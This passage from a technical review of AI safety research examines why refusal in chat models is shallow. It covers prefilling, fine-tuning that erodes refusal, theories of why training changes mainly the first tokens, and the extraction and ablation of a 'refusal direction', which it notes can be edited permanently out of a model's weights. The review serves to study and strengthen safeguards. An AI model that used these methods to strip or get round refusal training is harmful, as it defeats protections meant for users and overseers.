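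The "missing safeguard" and "ordinary coherence" explanations can both be true. General training teaches these models to continue an answer in line with its opening, and safety training rarely taught them to break off when that opening is harmful. Prefilling therefore supports the claim that refusal is shallow in position, provided the claim is about the model's output and not about whether the model still represents the request as harmful. The clearest evidence that the gap lies in safety training is that Llama-2-7B-Chat produced far fewer harmful answers from the same openings after Qi and colleagues retrained it on answers that begin harmfully and then turn to refusal.

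## What further fine-tuning does to refusal

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which prefilling does not, so it tests whether refusal survives further training. People routinely fine-tune open models for their own work, for instance on summaries in the format they want. Because training proceeds in small steps, researchers can stop after any step and check which behaviour has changed. If refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of a response, those tokens should change early in fine-tuning, and refusal should disappear as they do.

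### Where the first updates fall

Fine-tuning lowers the loss −ln p at every token of the example answers, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct token. The model computes these probabilities from a raw score for each token, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score has size 1 − p. Suppose an aligned model is fine-tuned on a harmful answer and initially gives the first token a probability of 0.001 and the tenth, given the tokens before it, 0.9. The losses are about 6.9 and 0.1, and the gradients have sizes 0.999 and 0.1. Training therefore pushes about ten times harder on the first token's score than on the tenth's, because the model would probably have written the tenth token anyway.

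Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The loss and gradient were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. On answers generated by the fine-tuned model, the KL divergence between it and the original model was also greatest at the early positions.

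Six updates seem far too few to teach a model the subject matter of such varied requests, so the model must have known most of it already. These measurements don't prove, though, that the early tokens caused the change. Tokens with large gradients influence each update most, but the update changes weights that the model uses at every position in the answer.

### Harmless training data

The same researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three ordinary tasks with no harmful content. Its ASR rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries, to 15.4% after training on turning questions into database queries, and to only 3.3% after training on arithmetic word problems. The ASR of a Gemma chat model rose from 1.8% to at most 2.9%. However, they trained Gemma with smaller steps, which may explain the difference better than more robust refusals would.

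Most of the increase in ASR came very early. Training on the summaries and the database queries ran for more than 600 updates, but the ASR had already reached 22.1% and 13.6%, respectively, after the first ten. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because chat training also leads the model to assign very high probability to openings like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" on ordinary requests. The new examples start directly with the summary or the query, so the loss at the first tokens is large, and so are the first updates. These updates may also affect the refusal prefixes, which occupy the same positions. The timing fits this hypothesis well.

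### Holding the first five tokens in place

If the early tokens are what matters, protecting them during fine-tuning should protect refusal. Qi and colleagues built a training objective that does this. At each position t, it multiplies the ordinary gradient by a weight

wₜ = 2 / (1 + r^βₜ),

where r is the probability that the model now gives the correct token, divided by the probability that the original aligned model gave it. At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the model makes the token more likely than the original did, r grows and the weight shrinks. The constant βₜ sets how quickly this happens. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was, its weight is about 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that. Training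 can therefore change most of the answer almost freely but soon loses its grip on the opening.

After training on harmful examples, the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 88.9% with the ordinary objective to 4.6% with the constrained one, and Gemma's fell from 81.6% to 1.9%. After training on dialogue summaries, Llama's ASR fell from 23.4% to 3.2%. These results also support the hypothesis, because protecting five tokens out of several hundred would leave most of the answer exposed if refusal depended on all of it.

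Llama's scores fell slightly, from 51.7 to 50.1 on summaries and from 41.7% to 37.4% accuracy on arithmetic problems. Gemma's scores did not fall on either task.

The result for summaries is weaker evidence than it looks. The constrained runs also began gently, with the step size growing over the first ten updates, and Qi and colleagues tested the two changes separately:

| Training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR after harmful examples | ASR after dialogue summaries |
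|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | 88.9% | 23.4% |
| Ordinary objective, gentle start | 89.4% | 3.8% |
| Constrained objective | 29.1% | 23.1% |
| Constrained objective, gentle start | 4.6% | 3.2% |

On the summaries, the gentle start produced practically all of the improvement, and the constraint alone did almost nothing. This still fits the idea that the first few oversized updates cause the damage, but it doesn't show that the damage is in the first five tokens. The case for the hypothesis therefore depends on the harmful examples, where the gentle start alone didn't help and the constraint produced most of the improvement.

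That case is fairly good. With a weak constraint of 0.1 at every position, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples was 86.2%. Strengthening the constraint at only the first five positions cut the rate to 4.6%. Applying the strong setting of 2 at every position lowered it only slightly further, to 0.5%, but accuracy fell to 2.1% when the model was fine-tuned on arithmetic. The reverse comparison, with a strong constraint on later tokens and a weak one on the first five, is missing.

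Even with a low ASR on direct requests, the constrained model might continue a harmful opening as readily as before fine-tuning, or more so, because it still learned from the later tokens of harmful answers at nearly full weight. A refusing opening doesn't guarantee a safe answer either. *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning can undermine safety even when it leaves that opening intact.

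### Newer models and gentler methods

Developers have changed their safety training since Llama 2. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with harmless data on two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained on examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers, and compared two methods. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a very common method that needs less computing power, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to them. They also tracked scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25%.

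| Model and method | ASR before | ASR after 100 examples | ASR after 5,000 | MMLU before | MMLU after 100 | MMLU after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

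Full fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples was enough to remove most refusals, and extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent this. In versions of Llama first trained on a further 256 or roughly 10,000 safety examples, the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse rose from 0% to 85.7% and 59.6%, respectively.

Guo and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of general ability as mild. That is fair for Qwen after 100 examples, but Llama lost almost 14 points on MMLU after the same number and scored little better than guessing after 5,000. With LoRA, 100 examples left both refusal and general knowledge intact, and refusal in Llama eroded only with much more data. Together with the effect of the gentle start on Llama 2, this suggests that the sudden collapse has a lot to do with how aggressive the training is, and that gentler training can still erode refusal more slowly.

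The collapse was easy to reverse. Retraining on ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after the 100-example run, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example run. Starting each answer with a refusal prefix, without retraining, cut the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the more heavily trained version. The researchers infer that the model can still recognize harmful requests after the fine-tuning. The quick relearning supports this better than the prefix result does, since a refusal prefix also keeps a base model from answering. The prefix result does show that much of the damage was to how the model begins its answers.

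Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found much less to worry about. They used LoRA to train four chat models with one to eight billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic, science questions and reading comprehension. They tested the models on 1,840 unsafe requests after each of five passes through the data. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes and then improved. By the last pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as when they started, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen was safer, and only the smallest model, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, was less safe on average. Task accuracy was generally highest after the last pass, so people would be most likely to use that version.

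An early dip in refusal followed by recovery is compatible with the finding that the first updates do the most damage. It also means that studies that stop early may measure refusal only near its lowest point. The account based on early tokens does not obviously explain the recovery, because training on arithmetic problems should not teach a model to refuse again.

Some of the replies counted as unsafe in these studies may be harmless. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained some models to answer with a single letter or word, and these models began to answer unsafe requests in the same way. They had stopped refusing, but their replies were meaningless and gave no harmful information. Llama Guard, the judge model, still labelled many of them unsafe. This mistake will exaggerate the ASR of any model that fine-tuning has badly damaged. Guo and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-4o mini, and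 it is unclear how much the problem affects their figures.

### Why harmless data should affect refusal at all

The spillover between openings is one of many explanations. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several others, including that safety depends on a small share of the weights, that some fine-tuning data resemble the safety data, and that models drift back towards their pre-training.

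Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from a puzzle. If only a few directions of change among billions of weights affect refusal, an unrelated task should almost never move the model along them. Write Δθ for the change in the weights. For small changes, the average drop in the log-probability of the desired safe answers is about

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F, the *Fisher information matrix*, is large in directions along which a small change in the weights alters the model's answers a lot. Suppose training begins at right angles to all the sensitive directions. The gradient changes as the weights move, and if it turns towards the sensitive directions, movement along them grows with the square of the training time t. The damage grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply it by 16.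 This would make a gradual process look like a sudden failure.

The proof assumes that the aligned model starts perfectly trained for the behaviour, and it covers only an initial period of unspecified length. More importantly, it assumes that the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues say that measuring this turn in a real model would take too much computation, so their claim that the loss of alignment is inevitable depends on a condition that has not been measured.

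The paper's experiments, on models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, support other parts of the theory. The sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. After full fine-tuning, the overlap between the weight change and those directions was mostly larger for the datasets that made the models more harmful. This relationship did not hold with LoRA, and none of the experiments measured the damage over time, which the fourth-power law predicts. The paper also states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but the Llama model's score went from 1.11 to 1.10, on a scale from 1 to 5, after LoRA training on either summaries or arithmetic.

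The gradients for a useful task and for safety may not start at right angles. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that they often point in opposing directions, so training would work against refusal from the first step. Guo and colleagues tested how much this conflict matters by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. The ASR still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A second way of choosing the examples made less difference, and in one case the supposedly safer set did more damage than the random one. Conflict between the gradients seems to worsen the loss of refusal but isn't necessary for it.

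Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a broader explanation called *elasticity*. They treat training as a form of data compression, in which a model's fit to each dataset depends on the dataset's size. Pre-training datasets are far larger than alignment datasets, so when later training disturbs the model, it loses the alignment first. To test part of this, they saved successive versions of a model during one pass of fine-tuning, then trained an earlier version towards a later one and the later one back towards the earlier. Training back towards the earlier version gave a lower training loss for every model and dataset they tried.

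They also predict a *rebound*, in which a model returns to its pre-trained state faster the further alignment has moved it away. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the theory, adds that the examples with the largest gradients contribute most to triggering this return. This would fit the large gradients on early tokens in Llama 2.

The results on Llama 3.1 are some evidence against the rebound, since the version with about 10,000 extra safety examples ended up safer than the one with 256. They aren't a proper test, though, because Ji and colleagues' claim is about training that opposes the alignment, and the Alpaca data is harmless. A return to pre-trained behavior also can't fully explain the effect of harmful data, because the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the HEx-PHI requests, while the chat model did so for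 88.9% after training on harmful examples.

### Whether refusal is unusually fragile

Elasticity would apply to anything a model learns lightly after pre-training, but Guo and colleagues argue that a model loses refusal more easily than other things it has learned. They trained the same two models on science questions and on knowledge of news articles, and then fine-tuned them on 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's accuracy on the science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, and Qwen's from 96.1% to 91.4%. On the news task, Llama's score fell from 46.2 to 39.8 and Qwen's from 39.4 to 37.9. These losses are small compared with the effect on refusal, where the same fine-tuning raised ASR by more than 55 points in both models.

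But the models could do most of this before the extra training. Llama started at 92.6% on the science questions and Qwen at 94.1%. On the news task, training raised Llama's score by only 1.6 points, from 44.6. In three of the four cases, training on the 100 Alpaca examples left the model scoring lower than it had before any task training, so the score showed no remaining gain from the task training. The exception was Qwen on the news task, which kept most of its 7.3-point gain. In the other cases, the models mainly retained older knowledge, and comparing that with refusal doesn't tell us how long a lightly trained behaviour normally lasts.

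The way researchers score refusal also makes its loss look abrupt. If the probability of a refusal prefix falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and a harmful opening has the remaining probability, a model that always picks the most probable token switches from refusing every time to complying every time. Accuracy over many science questions falls more gradually, because the model's margin for the correct answer varies from question to question.

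A fairer comparison would be another habit that chat training adds at the start of an answer, such as the cheerful "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" Fine-tuning on plain summaries trains against that opening from the first update. Together with Zhang and Wu's earlier finding that topic and style shift quickly and with very little capacity, this makes it seem more likely that refusal is fragile because it is a slight change to how answers begin than because it concerns safety. A direct test would teach a model a harmless opening habit from as many examples as its refusals, with equal confidence at the first token, and then check whether the two disappear at the same rate under training that targets neither.

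## Why training would change mainly the first tokens

Refusal training uses whole answers, often hundreds of tokens long, and the usual objectives give the opening no extra weight. If training still changes mainly the first few tokens, the cause must lie in the data or in how models learn. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which imply different remedies.

### The missing penalty

The simplest explanation, which Qi and colleagues give informally, is that training almost never covers what the model should do after a harmful opening. People don't write example answers that begin with burglary instructions and then turn into a refusal, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't include that case. RLHF scores only the model's own answers. Once the model begins nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, RLHF has little chance to penalise what it would write after a harmful opening.

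Suppose the model writes 10,000 answers to harmful requests during one stage of training. If 20% of them start harmfully, the model has 2,000 chances to learn to stop and refuse, but if only 0.1% do, it has ten. So as the model gets better at opening with a refusal, it learns less about how to continue after any other opening.

This explanation fits DPO less well. The rejected answer in a DPO pair can be a complete harmful answer, in which case training also lowers the probability of its late tokens, though that probability might move to other harmful tokens instead of to a refusal.

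### Confident predictions leave little to learn

Lyu, Jia and colleagues propose a cause that would also apply to DPO, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026). They say that a base model has *autoregressive consistency* on a set of texts if, for every text and every ε above zero, there is a position t_c after which

p_base(next token | all earlier tokens) > 1 − ε.

The assumption is that once enough of the text is in place, the model gives each token that follows a probability close to 1, both in the refusals and in the harmful answers in the training data.

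Supervised training would change mainly the first tokens because the gradient on the correct token's raw score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first refusal token has probability 0.02, its gradient is 0.98, which is 98 times the gradient of 0.01 for a late token with probability 0.99. The base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so training on the later tokens changes it very little.

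The proof uses the *softmax Jacobian*, a matrix A that records how much each token's probability changes when any token's raw score changes slightly. Its entries are

A_ij = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if i = j, and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise.

All the eigenvalues of A lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of its squared entries is at most the sum of its diagonal, 1 − Σpᵢ². If one token has a probability above 1 − ε, both sums are less than 2ε. Suppose a small weight change of size δ changes the scores by at most Cδ. The probabilities then change by less than C√(2ε)δ, and the loss gradient from each late token is below C√(2ε)/(1 − ε).

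The contrast between early and late tokens appears because the loss is −ln p, and its gradient divides the change in probability by p. A small Jacobian isn't enough to separate them. With only two options, the correct token's own entry in the Jacobian is 0.0196 at a probability of 0.02 and 0.0099 at 0.99, so both are small. Dividing each entry by its probability gives 0.98 and 0.01.

In DPO, the same bound applies to every late token of both the chosen and the rejected answer. DPO penalizes late harmful tokens, but the penalty has little effect if the model gives them a probability near 1.

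### Whether the theorem applies to real training

Lyu and colleagues extend the argument from one update to K updates. Late tokens become slightly less certain after each update, but their gradients stay small. The theorem concludes that the late probabilities end within a chosen tolerance ε₂ of the base model's, provided that the step size η satisfies

η ≤ (√(ε₀ + ε₂) − √ε₀) / (αKG).

Here ε₀ is the initial value of ε, G is an upper bound on the gradient's size, and α is a constant of at least C/√2. The permitted step size shrinks as the number of updates grows, so the condition limits how far the weights can move in total.

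That limit is severe enough to prevent most refusals if the scores at the first position are only as sensitive to the weights as the later scores. If ε₀ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.05, a late token's probability may fall from 0.99 to 0.94. With equal sensitivity, the same limit would keep a refusal token's probability at the first position from rising from 0.02 to more than about 0.12, so the model would still rarely refuse. For training to succeed at the start and leave the later positions alone, the early scores would have to be much more sensitive than the later ones, which the theorem doesn't establish. Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds at the early positions. Their result shows that sufficiently gentle training preserves late predictions, but it doesn't show that training strong enough to produce refusals would also preserve them.

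The assumption that late tokens are nearly certain is a bigger problem. In the paper's measurements on two Llama base models, the average probability of a late token levelled off at around 0.5. The average late gradient is then also about 0.5, however widely the individual probabilities vary, because 1 − p is linear in p. This makes the early gradient of 0.98 less than twice as large as the late one, instead of 98 times as large, as it was with a late gradient of 0.01. With ε = 0.5, the bound on the Jacobian no longer restricts anything.

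Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption holds only approximately, but argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many continuations mean the same thing. After "I cannot help with", a model may split its probability between "that", "this" and "your request" even though it is almost certain to keep refusing. The gradients on later tokens would then be large but would mostly affect wording. This seems the most plausible version of the idea. Testing it would require grouping tokens by whether they continue the refusal, but the theorem covers only exact tokens.

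### When the outcome is settled early

The theorem also doesn't cover RLHF, in which the model learns from its own samples. Young (2026) analyses that case in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished answer given its first t tokens, averaged over the model's possible completions. Young proves that the training signal at position t depends on how h_t varies with the choice of token there. If every token leads to the same expected harm, that position contributes nothing to the gradient of expected harm. Young calls the point after which expected harm no longer varies the *harm horizon*.

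The average variance in h_t that the choice of token t adds is its *harm information*, which limits the size of the gradient. Suppose a model refuses at the first token 20% of the time and otherwise complies. One compliant answer in ten turns back to a refusal at token 20. Refusals have a harm score of 0 and completed harmful answers a score of 1. The harm information is then

- at token 1: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9² ≈ 0.130
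- at token 20: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.072

Token 20 has about 36% of the total. After training raises the chance of an initial refusal to 98%, the values are about 0.016 and 0.0018, and token 20's share falls to about 10%, which illustrates the missing penalty. If answers that began by complying never switched to refusing, token 20 would have had no harm information even before training.

Young's conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however good the optimisation, holds only if the opening completely settles the outcome. An opening such as "Sure" isn't harmful in itself, and it settles the outcome only if the model almost always goes on to comply. The harm horizon therefore depends on something like autoregressive consistency, but in meaning rather than exact tokens.

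The objective that Young analyses adds λ times the expected harm to the KL divergence from the base model. Its exact optimum is

P*(y) ∝ P_base(y) × e^(−λ × Harm(y)).

Suppose the base model would turn back from a harmful opening 1% of the time, and the reward treats an answer that turns back as harmless and one that continues to the end as fully harmful. With λ = 5, the optimal model would turn back about 60% of the time. The standard objective already favours deep refusal here, but the model rarely writes the answers that could teach it to turn back. If the reward instead treats all answers with a harmful opening as equally harmful, turning back earns no extra reward, and the later tokens stay as they were in the base model.

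*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) provides some indirect evidence that the differences between good and bad answers appear early. Reward models and DPO models trained on only the first 40% to 50% of the tokens in each response performed about as well as those trained on full responses, or better. The same was true of responses written by people. But half a response is much more than five tokens, and the paper is about human preferences in general, not refusal.

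### Incomplete learning at later positions

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026), the conference version of the paper with the Llama 3.1 divergence curve. They argue that autoregressive training inherently gives later positions a weaker signal, so safety training starts to change the model's preferences there but doesn't finish. One proposed reason is that later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes their gradients. Another is that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

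Neither reason is well supported. In a transformer, attention connects each token directly to all earlier ones, so a longer context doesn't necessarily weaken the gradient. The paper defines a measure of gradient size at each position but reports no values for it. The measure covers only the loss at that position, so it would miss the contributions from later loss terms that the researchers consider important.

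Their evidence comes mainly from a remedy aimed at base-favoured tokens, those to which the base model gives the higher probability. They first tested it during generation, without retraining, by lowering the scores of these tokens at each step in proportion to the gap between the two models. With four tokens of each answer fixed, the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most benchmark scores changed little, though the score on ToxiGen, a test involving toxic language, fell from 53.3 to 48.6.

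The intervention enlarges a difference that already exists between the two models. If that difference had nothing to do with safety, enlarging it should not restore refusal. But the intervention was very strong, raising the divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10 nats, compared with about 1.8 at the start of the original model's answers. Some of the drop in ASR could come from damaged text rather than refusals, and the benchmark scores don't rule this out for answers to harmful requests.

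Bach and colleagues then applied the remedy during training. In harmful contexts, they penalised the squared scores of the 100 tokens most favoured by the base model. They also trained the model to imitate a "teacher" whose scores were 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. The penalty is an odd way to suppress a token, because it pushes scores towards zero and so raises negative ones.

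The table shows results under prefilling and, separately, after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. The paper calls its fine-tuning measure a rejection rate but treats lower values as safer, so the table labels it a rate of harmful answers.

| Model | ASR with prefilling, before | ASR with prefilling, after | Harmful answers after fine-tuning, before | Harmful answers after fine-tuning, after |
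|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0% | 0.5% | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 14.8% | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.9% | 44.3% | 24.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% | 10.7% | 4.7% |

These are substantial improvements, and scores on general benchmarks changed only slightly. According to the introduction, attacks fell by 96% to 98% across model families, but for prefilling, only Llama 2 came close to that reduction. The reduction was about 83% for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and 48% for Qwen2.5. In Qwen3, the number of safe answers with explicit reasoning about safety rose from 9 to 196 out of 384.

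The success of the remedy doesn't confirm the diagnosis. On Llama 2, Qi and colleagues' method of training on examples that return to a refusal cut the prefilling ASR to 0.8% and harmful answers after fine-tuning to the same 4.4%. Bach and colleagues also tried to repair models that fine-tuning had already made less safe. Harmful answers to direct requests fell to 1% or less in all three models, but the reported ASR under prefilling fell only from 78.4% to 44.5%, close to the 47.4% of the model before fine-tuning. The repair seems to have restored the effects of ordinary refusal training, including most of its shallowness.

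### Redistribution instead of removal

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model less likely to use its ability to write harmful text but doesn't remove that ability. The argument is based on studies of reasoning, which suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it acquired in pre-training.

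The formula for P* supports a version of this. The optimum multiplies each answer's probability in the base model by a positive number, so every answer the base model could give remains possible. If the base model complies 80% of the time and refuses otherwise, λ = 5 leaves a 2.6% chance of complying. Answers with equal harm scores also keep their relative probabilities. This fits the fine-tuning results, where a few updates brought back harmful answers that the model could hardly have learned so quickly.

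Redistribution doesn't explain why the change is shallow, though. Training could shift probability towards refusal at every position, as in the example where the model turned back 60% of the time. Shida and colleagues also infer from redistribution that refusal is unlikely to generalise to attacks outside the training data, but the shift could depend on an internal representation of harm that covers many unfamiliar requests. Their experiments measure how often attacks succeed, which can't distinguish redistribution from other explanations of weak refusal training.

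### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true together, but they predict different results if training changes. Suppose RLHF started some answers from harmful openings and kept the same reward. If the missing penalty is the problem, the model should learn to switch to refusing, as long as it sometimes does so by chance and gets a better score for it. If the opening alone determines the reward, the model should not learn this. Researchers can check the reward model directly by comparing its scores for answers that switch to refusing after a harmful opening and answers that don't.

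Researchers could separate the effect of autoregressive consistency from a general weakness at later positions by measuring gradients during refusal training for tokens with equal probability at different positions. If the gradients depend on the model's confidence, they should be similar. If later positions inherently receive less signal, the gradients should still be smaller later in the answer.

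There is some evidence against an inherent weakness in ordinary supervised training. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on answers that turn from harmful text to a refusal, its later predictions moved much further from the base model's. The refusal token at the turn is improbable in that context, so it should have a large gradient even deep in the answer. Ordinary supervised training can therefore change later positions when the data contains improbable tokens there. Young reasonably regards such data as a change to the objective, but it requires no new kind of loss.

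If the harm horizon matters, then when training moves the decision to a later token, the largest change should move there too. Ma and colleagues studied models that write an assessment and a decision before replying. They report that overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on what replaced it. This suggests that a reply's safety can depend on a token well after the opening.

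Young also proposes measuring the divergence and the probability of returning to a refusal at the same late positions. Transformers use the same weights at every position, so changes meant for the opening can alter later predictions by accident. Young expects this to produce some late divergence without making the model more likely to return to a refusal. This prediction needs testing, because the proof shows only that such changes don't correlate with harm, which is automatically true once the outcome is settled. Unless the model also becomes more likely to turn back from harmful text, the high divergence that *SAVeR²* reports throughout its safety data could come from changes in style or reasoning that leave refusal as shallow as before.

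## The experiments that found a refusal direction

The evidence so far comes from the text that models write and the probabilities they assign to it. This evidence can't show whether refusal is narrow in representation, because a change in the opening words could depend on one part of the model or on many. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether refusal changes too.

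In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the post that previewed their paper in April 2024, Arditi and colleagues explain that they first searched for a refusal circuit, meaning the individual neurons and attention heads that together produce a refusal. They found a rough outline but learned little from it. They then tried a simpler hypothesis, that very different harmful requests all produce the same internal feature and that the model refuses when this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

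Earlier work had made it plausible that inserting a refusal direction would make a model refuse harmless requests. Adding Zou and colleagues' harm direction to Vicuna-13B had raised its refusal rate on such requests by 8 percentage points. It was less clear whether erasing a refusal direction would stop a model from refusing. In 2023, Rimsky and colleagues had extracted a refusal direction that changed a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but steering against it did not make the model comply in open-ended answers.

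### Extracting a direction

The experiments covered 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. At every layer, they recorded the residual stream at the marker tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. For one layer and one position, let μ be the average vector over the harmful requests and ν the average over the harmless ones. The *difference-in-means* is

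r = μ − ν,

and r̂ = r / ‖r‖ is the same vector scaled to length 1. Averaging should cancel out whatever is particular to a single request, such as its topic, and leave what the harmful requests have in common. It can't separate harm from other differences between the two sets, though. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, which also differ from the harmful ones in subject and style.

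The researchers used the vector in two ways. *Addition* inserts it at the layer it came from, at every token position:

x′ = x + r.

*Directional ablation* removes it by projection:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂.

The researchers removed the refusal direction at every layer and every token position, so no part of the model could use it at any point in the answer.

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with a harmful mean of (5, 2) and a harmless mean of (1, −1). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.8, 0.6). The harmful mean has a component of 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 along this direction. Removing it gives

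(5, 2) − 5.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.84, −1.12).

The harmless mean has a component of only 0.2, and removing it also gives (0.84, −1.12). After ablation the two means are the same, so they no longer distinguish the two groups at this layer and position. Addition moves the harmless mean to (1, −1) + (4, 3) = (5, 2), which is the original harmful mean.

In this example, ablation barely moves the harmless mean because its component along r̂ was already close to zero. In a real model, it may not be. If both means lay ten units further along r̂, at (13, 8) and (9, 5), ablation would still move them to (0.84, −1.12), far from anything the model normally produces. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this criticism and reports that one model, built on the recurrent RWKV architecture instead of a transformer, produced nonsense under directional ablation. A safer edit would set the component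 to its usual value on harmless requests, not to zero.

### Choosing one direction for each model

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers and five marker tokens before the reply, which gives 160 candidate directions. To choose among them, Arditi and colleagues used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and a quick score that requires only the first token of the reply. If P is the total probability of the tokens that usually open a refusal, such as "I", the score is

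ln(P / (1 − P)).

The score is about 3.9 when P is 0.98, zero when P is 0.5, and about −3.9 when P is 0.02. The researchers picked the direction whose removal gave the lowest average score on the harmful requests, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction had to raise the average score on harmless requests above zero. Removing it had to change the next-token probabilities on harmless requests by no more than 0.1 nats of KL divergence. The direction also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, since one very close to the output might only block particular words.

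With so many candidates, one might do well on 64 requests partly by luck, so the researchers ran the main tests on separate requests. Choosing one direction doesn't show that the others would have failed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports several distinct refusal directions that act much like a single control.

### Removing and adding the direction

The researchers tested removing the direction on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Refusals dropped sharply in all 13 models. Llama Guard 2 labelled many of the new answers unsafe, which suggests that the models were complying and not just refusing in unfamiliar words. The researchers tested adding the direction on 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, and the models began to refuse them. In an example from the earlier post, Gemma 7B refused to list five books on machine learning,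 on the grounds that doing so would be unethical and potentially harmful.

The claim that the direction is *necessary and sufficient* for refusal is based on these results. It is necessary in the sense that the model stops refusing harmful requests without it, and sufficient in the sense that adding it produces a refusal even when the request gives no reason to refuse. Both claims describe average results in these tests. The second also assumes that the rest of the model is intact, since later layers still have to turn the direction into words.

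Anyone with a model's weights can make the removal permanent by editing them so that no layer can write along the direction.

The researchers tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public test set, and the results varied much more than the simple claim suggests. Llama 2 and Qwen come with a default *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, so the researchers tested them with and without it. The table gives the share of requests for which each edited model produced the harmful behaviour.

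| Edited model | With system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default prompt explicitly tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's does little more than describe it as a helpful assistant. The most likely explanation is that the edited Llama models could still follow a written instruction to be safe, even though removing the direction had disabled the refusal habit they had learned in training. The direction was not strictly necessary for safe behaviour in Llama 2 with its system prompt, since the two larger models still avoided the harmful behaviour more than 90% of the time.

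### What the removal left intact

Removing the direction changed the scores of the largest model in each family by at most 1.5 points on MMLU, school science questions and arithmetic word problems, with some scores rising and others falling. Refusal therefore seems to be separate from the models' general competence, which is half of what "narrow in representation" means. If the removal had ruined the models, we could have learned little about how refusal works from its loss.

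The search method partly explains the stable benchmark scores, because it rejected directions that changed the model's predictions on harmless requests too much. But this limit applied only to next-token probabilities on 32 requests, so it did not guarantee stable scores on thousands of benchmark questions. It is also informative that the researchers found a direction within this limit in every model.

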